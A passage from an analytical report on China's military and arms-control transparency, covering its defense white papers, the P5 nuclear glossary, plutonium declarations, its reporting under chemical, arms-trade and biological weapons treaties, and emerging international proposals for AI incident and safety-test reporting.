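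Reassuring foreigners is a form of messaging, so a white paper can do both. It matters more whether the paper gives readers facts they can use and test. The 2013 personnel figures and the 2015 naval strategy meet that standard, but much of the rest does not. China's papers score high for describing friendly exchanges and low for describing weapons, as one would expect if they were written to improve its image. However, several Southeast Asian papers disclosed just as little about weapons, so this pattern alone does not prove that publicity was the main aim.

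The deeper disagreement is over what reassures other countries. A 2012 article in Beijing Review argued that openness about intentions matters most, that China's intentions are peaceful, and that Western standards of military transparency are unsuitable for judging China. Kiselycznyk and Saunders argue that China's papers do not explain how its growing forces serve its stated goals, so outsiders cannot judge whether its peaceful intentions are genuine. Their criticism has force because a government planning a war would publish the same peaceful statements.

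Still, detailed disclosure does not always reassure a rival. Japan's 2026 defense paper runs to roughly 600 pages, and Chinese state media covered it under the headline *Japan's new defense white paper seen as laying groundwork for military expansion* (杨, 2026). The detail does provide a shared set of facts to argue about, but in China's case foreigners supply most of them. Kiselycznyk and Saunders observed in 2010 that Chinese academics writing about their own country's forces relied on Western estimates, and that the white papers of Japan and Taiwan contained more about Chinese military capabilities than China's did.

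China's forces have grown a great deal since 2019, but it has stopped publishing the defense papers. Deterrence, the third of Chen's purposes, might have given a stronger China reason to disclose more. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, Chinese military writers have long held that transparency favors the strong, and one of their strategy texts recommends parades, joint exercises and military visits as ways to display strength. China has continued these displays, and at a parade in September 2025 it showed a new type of DF-31 intercontinental missile (photograph in Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). A parade can deter an adversary without disclosing how many of the missiles China has.

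## The nuclear glossary, treaty reports and plutonium declarations

As of its November 2025 white paper, China had never published the number of its nuclear warheads. It has still taken part in three multilateral nuclear reporting efforts. It coordinated a glossary of nuclear terms for the P5, it reports on how it carries out the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for years it declared its stock of civil plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only the plutonium declarations consisted mainly of figures, and China filed its last known one in September 2017.

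### From a bilingual dictionary to a five-power glossary

The glossary grew out of talks between a committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The two groups had been meeting for almost twenty years by 2008. Even with interpreters and bilingual members, they kept finding that the two sides understood the same term differently. In April 2006 they agreed that a joint glossary was worth attempting.

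The National Academies' *English-Chinese Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in April 2008 with about 1,000 terms. The Chinese team drew up the first list, and the Chinese and American teams revised it by email and at three joint meetings. Most terms needed only a translation. The teams wrote a common definition when a term had one meaning in one language but several possible counterparts in the other, and they listed the competing meanings when people used a term differently within one language. The project was unofficial but close to both governments. The U.S. Department of Energy paid for the American work, the head of the Chinese team came from the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons, and one of the Chinese reviewers worked for the armed forces' weapons procurement department.

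The National Academies describe the P5 glossary as an outgrowth of this project. A P5 official interviewed for *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo 2020) traced the idea to treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be right, since the scientists had shown that the work was feasible with China and the diplomats knew from experience why it was useful. The five governments agreed to work on the glossary at their first conference, in London in 2009, and in 2011 set up a working group led by China.

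The group met in Beijing each September from 2012 to 2014. China then submitted the first edition on behalf of all five governments at the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a diplomatic note (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China*, 2015). Members hold these conferences about every five years to assess how well they are keeping to the treaty.

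Relations among the five then worsened, and they held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018. China took over as coordinator in July 2018 and hosted a conference in Beijing in January 2019, where the five agreed to resume work on the glossary. The working group met three times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020. The five announced in London that the text was ready, subject to approval in their capitals. Approval, or further editing, took until 2021, and on December 31 of that year China submitted the second edition on behalf of the P5 (2021).

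No third edition of the glossary had appeared by November 2025, when the Chinese government still counted two. In 2015 the P5 said they meant to revise and update the glossary, but in the second edition they promised only to keep discussing its subjects. China coordinated the P5 again from August 2024 to August 2025 without producing a new edition.

### How the five chose the terms

The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) defines 227 terms in Chinese, English, French and Russian. The group's 2022 glossary, which has the same title, supplements it with 60 more. The English foreword's phrase "60 new terms" could suggest a larger replacement, but the Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total, and the index lists 60. The five governments have therefore agreed on 287 entries in all, at seven formal meetings.

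The working group proceeded step by step and by consensus, so any of the five governments could keep a term out. The scientists could record a disagreement in their glossary by printing both meanings, but the governments printed only one definition for each term. Time also limited the second edition. Before it was finished, a P5 official told Hoell and Persbo that the group could hardly get through its list, since the five had expected in 2015 that the work would take several years. China wanted a long document that would show progress.

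Borrowing definitions was the quickest way to lengthen the glossary. The next table shows how many entries in the 2022 edition cite an outside source, which is almost always an IAEA publication.

| Part of the 2022 edition | Entries | Credited to an outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and disarmament | 9 | 0 |
| Nuclear testing and monitoring | 4 | 0 |
| Production of nuclear material | 7 | 4 |
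| Non-proliferation | 6 | 6 |
| Nuclear energy | 10 | 7 |
| Safety and security | 10 | 10 |
| Verification, monitoring and inspection | 12 | 0 |
| Appendix | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 27 |

The five nuclear-weapon states therefore took nearly half of the new definitions from elsewhere, but they credited no source for any of the new definitions on weapons or verification. Uncredited wording may still be borrowed. The 2015 edition, for example, uses the definition of a ballistic missile from New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, without mentioning the treaty.

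In the first edition, the five nuclear powers also explained other countries' obligations in far more detail than their own forces. Only 15 of its 227 terms are in the chapter on arms control, policy and weapons. The chapter on non-proliferation takes up more than half of the main text and largely covers IAEA inspection and accounting rules, which apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons.

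### What the definitions settle and what they leave out

The 2015 edition has a section called "Strategic Policy" with a single entry, nuclear parity. Under its definition, two countries are at parity when the quantity, quality and effectiveness of their nuclear forces "are perceived to be approximately equal". The entry gives no way to measure effectiveness and does not indicate whether any two of the five are at parity.

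The 2022 edition adds three policy terms. "De-target" refers to a risk-reduction step in which "missile systems are not targeted on the national territory of any state in peacetime". Nuclear declaratory policy is the nuclear policy that a government announces publicly. Positive security assurances are promises to help a non-nuclear country that suffers or faces a nuclear attack.

Neither edition's policy section defines deterrence, first use or strategic stability, the terms the five most often argue over. Deterrence is a particular problem between China and the United States because the usual Chinese word for it, *weishe*, can also cover forcing an adversary to do something, which English-speaking strategists call compellence. A Chinese official and an American one could both endorse "deterrence" and mean different things. The glossary was meant to reduce that kind of confusion, so the omission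 is serious.

Some of the agreed definitions are broad enough to suit everyone. The definition of nuclear disarmament covers the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons and "any measure" that contributes to it, so a government that has just enlarged its arsenal could count almost any friendly meeting as disarmament.

The definitions of transparency bear most directly on China. In 2015 the five nuclear-weapon states defined it as a state's "voluntary disclosure of information relating to its national security policies", meant to give assurance about both "strategic intentions and capabilities". China thus got the other four to accept in writing that transparency is voluntary, and accepted in return that it covers capabilities. In 2022 the five defined a transparency measure as a "voluntary or agreed" step to provide information on "plans, activities or capabilities". This wording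 allows for negotiated as well as voluntary disclosure, and omits intentions.

Agreeing to the glossary does not bind China to anything. According to both forewords, the glossary has no legal status, does not change the meaning of any term in a treaty or national law, and commits nobody to a position in future talks.

The four language versions do not always match either. The French entry describes nuclear stockpile stewardship, the upkeep of warheads without test explosions, as an American program, while the other versions describe it as something any country might do. The Russian definition of declaratory policy concerns the use of nuclear forces, while the English one concerns nuclear forces in general. Where the English text refers to an international "arrangement", the French text usually adds that it is not legally binding. These differences are small, but a treaty negotiator would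 have to remove them.

### Whether the glossary was worth the work

P5 officials defended the glossary to Hoell and Persbo as the "nuts and bolts" of disarmament. Before two governments can count or dismantle warheads together, they have to agree on what a warhead is and when it counts as dismantled. The officials also rejected the complaint about borrowed definitions, arguing that adopting an existing definition reaffirms the earlier work behind it. That argument is stronger for China than for the other P5 states. The United States and Russia had used much of the weapons vocabulary in treaties with each other for years, whereas China had never negotiated limits on its nuclear forces with either. China's acceptance of the same vocabulary removes one small obstacle to such negotiations.

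The second edition also filled a gap that critics had identified in the 2015 edition, which lacked vocabulary for disarmament. In 2022 the five states added the term "warhead dismantlement" and a chapter of twelve terms on verification. One of these is the information barrier, defined as equipment or procedures that let inspectors take the measurements they need without revealing classified details. An inspector might confirm, for example, that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. By agreeing to this definition, China recognized, at least on paper, a way to check a weapon without exposing its design.

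Supporters also value the habit of cooperation, because officials from five rival governments had to meet repeatedly and agree on every line. But this habit depended on good relations more than it sustained them. The working group's history lists no meetings between September 2014 and February 2019, a period that includes the two years in which the five held no formal conference. Work on the glossary resumed because China decided to revive the wider process.

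The main objection is that the glossary discloses nothing about any country's forces. The five presented both editions as a way to carry out a 2010 commitment to "further enhance transparency and increase mutual confidence". They define transparency as disclosing information about national security policies. The glossary contains only definitions of terms, so it doesn't meet that definition, though it may have increased confidence.

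Some critics went further and argued that the glossary replaced harder steps. Hoell and Persbo quote an earlier warning that outsiders would see it as "lightweight" or a distraction from real disarmament, and another critic who called it an insult to countries without nuclear weapons. The P5 process did drift from its original aim. When British defense secretary Des Browne proposed it in 2008, he wanted the five countries' nuclear laboratories to study how to verify disarmament, but a P5 ambassador later said the focus had shifted to building trust and transparency.

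It is harder to show that the glossary caused the drift. In 2019, Britain was also leading talks among the five on nuclear doctrine, and France was leading talks on a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The doctrine group met in New York that October after exchanging documents, but its next meeting fell through because one country's experts were unavailable. Negotiations on the production ban had not begun, and Hoell and Persbo's interviewees did not blame the glossary for that. The most likely reason the five finished the glossary first is that it required the least of them.

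### China's reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Treaty members agreed at the review conferences of 2000 and 2010 that governments should report on how they carry out the treaty. The 2010 conference also encouraged the treaty's five nuclear powers to agree on a standard form. They settled on common headings, but each decides what to write under them.

The next table compares what the five had made public about their warheads by the time of the 2015 conference.

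| State | Warhead figures public by the 2015 conference |
|---|---|
| United States | 4,717 in its military stockpile in September 2014 |
| France | 300 |
| United Kingdom | No more than 120 operationally available |
| Russia | No total; a count of deployed strategic warheads under New START |
| China | None |

China was therefore the only one of the five without any public warhead figure. Russia also kept its total secret, but the New START count gave outsiders a partial figure that American inspectors could check. China's treaty reports have described its no-first-use policy and general restraint instead of giving a number.

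The difference between China and the others has narrowed since then, partly because others have become less open. In 2021 the United Kingdom raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and stopped publishing the number that were operationally available. It still publishes the ceiling, while China does not publish one.

China had submitted six reports under the treaty by November 2025, according to its State Council Information Office, which said they explained both its nuclear policy and the development of its nuclear capabilities. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted another in April 2026, shortly before that year's review conference. It opens by calling the treaty a cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation and cites the reporting requirements of 2000 and 2010. A warhead total in this report would be surprising, because five months earlier the government had defended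 putting intentions before numbers.

China has kept submitting these treaty reports, unlike its UN spending reports. Their main weakness is what they contain.

### Why the plutonium declarations matter

Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Separated plutonium can become new reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. In 1998 the IAEA published guidelines under which nine countries, including all of the P5, report to it each year how much separated plutonium they have in civil use. The commitment is voluntary and does not cover military stocks.

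A declaration can be informative. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018), Japan reported that it owned 47.3 tons of plutonium at the end of 2017, including 10.6 tons in Japan. A separate Japanese government report gave the amounts in Britain and France to the nearest kilogram.

China sent its last known plutonium declaration on September 18, 2017, with figures for December 31, 2016 (IAEA, *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium*, 2017). Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* dates the end of the declarations to 2017, which is a little misleading because China did file that year. The first missing declaration is the one covering 2017, which was due in 2018.

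China had been declaring a small plutonium stock of about 41 kilograms, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms per weapon. The declarations became more important just as they stopped, because China was planning to produce much more plutonium. In December 2017 it began building the first of two large fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and it was expanding its ability to reprocess used fuel.

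China does not seem to have given a public reason for stopping. Late filing is a poor explanation, since Al Jazeera notes that the nine countries sometimes file up to a year late, and China's delay has been far longer. Bureaucratic neglect is possible, given China's irregular spending reports, but China filed plutonium figures regularly before it stopped.

Some American specialists suspect a military motive. Christopher Ford, who had recently led the U.S. State Department's work on nonproliferation, argues in *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* (2021) that the civil program could let China expand its arsenal very quickly. He draws on a study of how much weapons-grade plutonium the breeder reactors could make if China diverted it. Neither the reactors nor the missing declarations show that China has diverted any plutonium.

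Other facts make the suspicion hard to dismiss. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, China announced in 1987 that one of its two military plutonium plants would stop reprocessing for weapons, and the other had stopped production by 1989. A large new arsenal might therefore need a new source of plutonium. China is also the only one of the five that has not declared a moratorium on producing such material for weapons, and Western officials asked Hoell and Persbo why it had not done so if it did not plan a much larger arsenal. Resuming the declarations would let outsiders see whether the civil stock was growing at the rate the reactors require, though it would not fully answer the officials' question.

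When China left the arms register, other governments knew what would bring it back, but China has stated no grievance they could address to get it to restart its plutonium declarations.

### China's argument for putting intentions first

In the 2025 white paper, China set out its doctrine of nuclear transparency, which holds that each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose, in light of its security and circumstances, and that disclosure should increase trust between the major powers. The government argues that in present conditions "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and it calls its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first the most practical measure. It does not reject all disclosure about weapons, and it points out that it notified other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

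The best argument for this doctrine is that a small nuclear force needs secrecy to survive. China's policy is to strike back only after a nuclear attack, so some of its weapons must survive that attack. Suppose a country has 100 missiles at known sites, and each incoming warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If an enemy fires two warheads at every site, each missile has a 4 percent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2), so about four remain. If the country has another 50 missiles that the enemy cannot find, about 54 remain, enough to devastate the attacker in return.

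Revealing even the total number of weapons can be dangerous. An enemy that has found 100 missiles and knows there are only 100 can be confident that it has found them all. If it doesn't know the total, it has to worry about missiles it has missed. Secrecy then deters a first strike without extra weapons, and a country that feels safe with a small arsenal has less reason to build a large one. The British government argued similarly in 2021 that ambiguity about its operational warheads would complicate an attacker's calculations.

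This argument was more persuasive when China's arsenal was small. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) cites a Pentagon estimate of around 600 operational warheads and a U.S. intelligence forecast of roughly 1,000 by 2030. That is still far below the American and Russian arsenals, so China can reasonably ask those two countries to cut first. But 600 warheads is at least twice what France disclosed in 2015, and France has kept a survivable force at sea while publishing a total. China could also publish a ceiling or a rounded figure without revealing where its missiles are.

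Secrecy also failed to hide the expansion, which became public in 2021, and other governments have since planned around American estimates of its size and purpose. The U.S. government had already complained in its 2018 nuclear policy review that China's "lack of transparency" about the scope and scale of its modernization raised questions about its intentions. Chinese officials told Hoell and Persbo that the purpose was only to ensure that enough weapons would survive a first strike. That may be true, but a force built to survive an attack can look from outside like one built to threaten others, and the number of weapons is one of the few clues for telling them apart.

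Chinese officials' defense of the no-first-use pledge shows the main difficulty with putting intentions first. When Western critics objected that nobody could verify the pledge, the officials answered in 2020 that China had no "launch-on-warning posture", meaning that it was not ready to fire its missiles as soon as it detected an incoming attack. They were supporting a statement about intentions with a fact about how China keeps its forces. The 2025 white paper listed early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China was improving, and U.S. intelligence agencies believe that China is developing the ability to launch its silo-based missiles on warning. Firing after an enemy has launched could still be consistent with no first use, but it would leave Chinese commanders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, and the officials' 2020 answer could no longer reassure other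 governments.

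## China's conduct where reporting is binding or inspected

China's record is better under treaties that require it to report, including one that sends foreign inspectors to check, than under the two voluntary UN mechanisms. It met every known deadline of the Chemical Weapons Convention from 2024 to early 2026, and by October 2025 it had filed every report it owed under the Arms Trade Treaty. Its declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are much harder to judge.

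### What China declares about its chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned making, storing and using chemical weapons since 1997. Many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk. Members must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

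Each government declares its past activities within 90 days of the end of the year. It also forecasts the coming year's activities, 90 days ahead for Schedule 1 facilities and 60 days ahead for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, publishes the filing dates. China's dates in the table come from the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) and *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

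| Declaration | Deadline | China filed |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2023 | March 30, 2024 | March 28, 2024 |
| Forecast for 2025, Schedule 1 | October 2, 2024 | September 11, 2024 |
| Forecast for 2025, Schedules 2 and 3 | November 1, 2024 | October 30, 2024 |
| Activities in 2024 | March 31, 2025 | March 12 and 21, 2025 |
| Forecast for 2026, Schedule 1 | October 2, 2025 | September 15, 2025 |
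| Forecast for 2026, Schedules 2 and 3 | November 1, 2025 | October 31, 2025 |
| Activities in 2025 | March 31, 2026 | By the deadline |

China says it has filed all its chemical declarations on time since the treaty took effect. The OPCW's dates support this claim for recent years, but China's similar claim about its UN spending reports is false for at least some years. Many governments file late, and 20 of the 88 that declared activities for 2023 missed the deadline, including Denmark, Ireland and Singapore.

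China has more to declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention than most countries. *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023), from its foreign ministry, lists 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection. The ministry put that at about 28 percent of the world total, which is plausible given that the OPCW counted 5,072 inspectable facilities worldwide at the end of 2024. Most of China's are ordinary chemical plants. Its implementation report for 2015, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, divides an earlier total of 1,425 into 38 Schedule 2 facilities, 176 Schedule 3 facilities and 1,211 others.

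### How inspectors check the declarations

The OPCW can inspect only a small share of these sites. In 2024 it carried out 200 industry inspections worldwide, according to OPCW (2025).

| Type of facility | Inspectable facilities | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

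At that rate, inspectors would visit an ordinary plant about once every 32 years. The OPCW therefore relies on the government's declaration for most plants, backed by a small chance of a visit.

Inspectors do find mistakes. In 108 of the 200 inspections, they recommended that the government add information to its declarations, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors also visited three plants that turned out not to be inspectable, because the governments had declared them wrongly. The OPCW doesn't publish these results by country.

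The OPCW also compares exporters' and importers' declarations, much as researchers do with the arms register. Of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in 2023, 567 showed discrepancies. A binding treaty evidently doesn't make two governments' figures agree, but the OPCW has staff who contact the governments and try to resolve the differences, which nobody at the UN does for arms transfers.

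### China's count of 701 inspections

China's State Council Information Office wrote in its November 2025 white paper that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It said China had declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member.

The available outside evidence supports the industrial figure. UNODA records that the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China during 2024. China's own running totals are also consistent with one another. They rose from 429 at the end of 2015 to 621 in April 2023 and 710 in March 2025. The March 2025 total comes from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

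The purpose of the other 193 inspections is less clear. In April 2023 the foreign ministry divided its total into 475 inspections of declared chemical facilities and 146 concerning chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China. If all 193 concerned Japanese weapons, 47 of them took place between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The OPCW counted only 13 in 2024, which would leave an implausibly high 34 for the rest of 2023. The white paper probably included inspections of China's military chemical laboratory in the 193, since the laboratory is not "civilian".

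That laboratory belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of China's Academy of Military Sciences, and handles Schedule 1 chemicals. An OPCW team made a technical visit there in June 2019. China has therefore let an international body into a military research site, which none of the voluntary mechanisms calls for.

The total of 701 mainly reflects the size of China's chemical industry. From January 2018 to April 2023, China received 84 inspections of declared chemical facilities, while the OPCW carried out 804 worldwide from 2018 to 2022. China thus received about a tenth of the inspections, although it had more than a quarter of the inspectable sites. The pandemic explains some of the gap, since China received only 15 of these inspections in 2022, under a temporary arrangement. The OPCW also inspects Schedule 1 and 2 sites much more often than the ordinary plants that make up most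 of China's list. In 2023, China asked the OPCW not to add to the burden on industry and to spread inspections evenly among regions.

### American doubts about China's chemical research

At an OPCW conference in November 2024, Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, raised concerns about Chinese work on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins, according to The Washington Times (2025). Pharmaceutical-based agents are drugs, such as powerful anesthetics, that could incapacitate or kill people if used as a weapon. The treaty bans their use as weapons, but many are not on its schedules. Routine inspections cover plants that make declared chemicals, so even 701 clean inspections would reveal little about drug research in a laboratory China had no duty to declare.

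Raising a concern is also weaker than accusing China of a violation. The State Department's 2022 report listed Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, but not China, as having failed to uphold their commitments under the chemical treaty (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

The treaty lets any member respond to such suspicions by requesting a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. No government requested one in 2024. A request could expose intelligence sources, and an inspection that found nothing would strengthen the accused government's position. The American concern about China therefore remains untested.

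Syria's case shows that inspectors can expose a false declaration but may need years to establish the truth. After questions from the OPCW, Syria amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a production facility and four research sites it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open.

### The weapons Japan left behind

China also gains from the chemical treaty. Japanese troops abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and the Chinese government says these have since injured or killed more than 2,000 people. The treaty obliges Japan to provide the money, experts and facilities to destroy the weapons. By China's count, the work has missed four deadlines.

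China's most prominent demand at the OPCW is that Japan destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. China called this the most outstanding issue in the destruction of chemical weapons in October 2024 (China, 2024) and put it first again in its statement to the members' conference in November 2025. Inspections keep international attention on Japan's progress, which gives China a reason most other members lack to want a strong OPCW.

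China and Japan report almost the same number of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665. The two countries excavate the weapons together and OPCW inspectors visit the sites, so the governments can settle most disagreements by examining them. China also uses a figure of about 400,000 items discovered, which probably includes weapons that searchers have located but not yet dug up.

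China has been less receptive to new OPCW powers. In June 2018, China voted against the decision that led the OPCW to start identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It then voted against the organization's budget five years in a row because the budget paid for that work. China argues that the team doing these investigations has no basis in the treaty. It evidently accepts inspections under rules it has ratified more readily than investigations that a majority of members adds later.

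### Private reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2020. Unlike the arms register, the treaty makes reporting on small arms compulsory. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025) places China among the 67 of 113 members with reports due that had filed all of them by October 5, 2025. Under the treaty's timetable, that should mean four reports from China, covering 2021 to 2024.

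China's report on 2024 counted as on time because it arrived by June 7, 2025, a week after the formal deadline. Only 50 members met that cutoff. Germany and the United Kingdom filed later, and France had not filed by October. It is less clear whether China's earlier reports were on time.

All of China's reports have been private, so only the treaty's secretariat and other members can read them. Of the 72 members that had reported on 2024, 22 did so privately, and China is one of ten that have never filed a public report. The treaty also lets governments leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Some governments disclose such omissions in their public reports. Poland, for example, says it leaves out donations to Ukraine. The public cannot tell whether China's reports have similar omissions, or whether they include the small arms that its register returns usually omit.

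Other members can read China's reports but have limited means of checking them. The treaty has no inspectors, and Pakistan and Algeria, two of China's important customers, don't belong to it and so file no reports to compare with China's.

Joining the treaty probably did little to make China report its arms trade more regularly, because China had already reported to the voluntary register for almost every year of the previous decade. Any extra information China has disclosed because of the treaty has gone to other governments, not the public.

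### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and does not require yearly declarations. Its members later agreed to exchange information each year on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefense research, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons programs. This commitment is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to report but do not violate the treaty if they don't. Most of the declarations are not public.

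China's 2025 white paper doesn't mention the country's yearly biological declarations, but it gives an exact total for chemical inspections. It says China "always fully and rigorously fulfills" its obligations under the convention and names the government bodies that carry it out.

The United States disputes this. In its 2022 compliance report, the State Department said that China had worked on offensive biological weapons until 1987 and had failed to disclose the full extent of that work, according to The Washington Times (2022). China joined the convention in 1984, so if the American account is right, China violated it for about three years. Chinese officials had also refused for a second year to meet American officials about these concerns. The U.S. State Department (2025) still included a section on China's compliance with the convention and, according to The Washington Times, said that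 the dismantling of the old program had never been verified.

The convention provides no inspectors, so nobody could have used it to verify this, and China cannot use it to clear itself. Other governments may be unable to tell a complete declaration from a misleading one unless they have their own intelligence.

China says it wants a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism". This is some evidence that it doesn't reject inspection in principle. But the United States abandoned negotiations on such a protocol in 2001, and China has since been able to support one without having to admit any inspectors.

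### Whether legal duty explains the difference

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Arms Trade Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Politically binding |
| Inspection | Routine, and on request | None | None |
| Publicity | Filing dates and totals public; declarations confidential | China's reports closed to the public | Mostly not public |
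| Military sensitivity | Low for most sites, high for the military laboratory | Moderate | High for biodefense work and past programs |
| China's record | On time for every known deadline, 2024–2026 | Every report due by October 2025 filed | Completeness disputed by the United States |

All five recognized nuclear powers filed their chemical declarations for 2023, 2024 and 2025 on time, but only France reported its 2024 military spending in time for the UN's printed document. Because three other powers' punctuality also varied with the reporting mechanism, China's uneven record can't be entirely a matter of national habit.

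Legal force alone doesn't explain the difference. The Arms Trade Treaty is also binding, but only 44 percent of its members reported on time in 2025, while 77 percent of declaring states met the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline in 2024. The OPCW needs the declarations to plan its inspections, and it reminds governments of the deadline and publishes which ones met it. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which gives China, with its huge chemical industry, a commercial reason to belong.

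The treaty has also made reporting part of the routine work of China's government. China has regulations on controlled chemicals, a coordinating body of 17 government departments, a national office in its industry ministry, and an online system for collecting data and preparing declarations. Provinces and some cities have their own offices. China reports on more than a thousand sites by the deadline, which is further evidence that a lack of administrative capacity does not explain its missing UN spending reports.

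The rival explanation is that China joins treaties that require little of it and then complies. This fits the Arms Trade Treaty well. China already compiled most of the data for the register, and the treaty let it keep its reports private and withhold sensitive details. China also gained diplomatic credit by joining, since the United States had renounced its signature the year before.

It fits the chemical treaty less well. China has had to admit foreign inspectors hundreds of times, and some of them have entered a military institute. But most of the burden falls on civilian companies, and the treaty gives China a legal claim against Japan. Giving up chemical weapons was also a smaller sacrifice for China because it had nuclear weapons.

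Both explanations are probably partly right. China chose treaties whose burdens it could accept, and binding deadlines and inspectors then helped keep its reporting regular. China has never accepted a binding duty to disclose forces it is rapidly expanding, so its record can't show how it would treat one. No treaty requires it to publish how many warheads it has, and the plutonium declarations it stopped making were voluntary.

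The nearest case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 but has not ratified. Between December 2016 and August 2025, six monitoring stations in China were certified for the network that would help detect a secret nuclear test. The treaty has not entered into force, so other members cannot yet demand an inspection in China.

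## AI reporting proposals and China's response so far

China has no known treaty duty to tell other governments about its artificial intelligence. In autumn 2026, Britain, France, the UN Secretary-General and others proposed arrangements that would move toward such a duty. China has agreed to set up a channel with the United States for serious AI incidents, but otherwise it has mostly offered principles and plans for new institutions. Within China, companies have to report a good deal about their AI systems to regulators.

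### What an AI report could contain

Existing rules and recent proposals cover six kinds of information, from statements of policy to military systems.

| Information | Proposal or rule that covers it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on military AI | A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution asking for governments' views | Governments |
| Serious incidents | The Manchester Compact, the Paris Call and the US-China channel | Companies and governments |
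| Results of safety tests | The Paris Call | Companies and governments |
| Large training runs | The European Union's AI Act | Companies |
| Computing capacity | A US executive order, revoked in January 2025 | Companies |
| Military systems in use | A US-led declaration of 2023, in part | Governments |

Policy statements require the least disclosure, since a government can write one without revealing a single system. Incident reports require more, and they are central to the latest proposals. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles. Under one of them, governments and the public would learn about the risks, and developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. The outline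 does not define an incident, set a deadline, or commit a government to pass a company's report on to other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, plans to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting. As a G20 member, China will have a say in whatever the group adopts.

The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, is more detailed. According to the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Each signer would presumably decide which findings are sensitive, much as members of the Arms Trade Treaty decide what to withhold. The language on incidents is weaker. Signers "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing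 timely information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

China did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch list has nine of each. Neither includes a Chinese company. The US government did not sign either, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The Paris Call therefore covers some of the leading American models through their developers, but no Chinese models.

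Other proposals are broader and less specific. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. At a Security Council meeting in September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, both of which any reporting scheme would need. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes similar requests from the heads of American AI companies.

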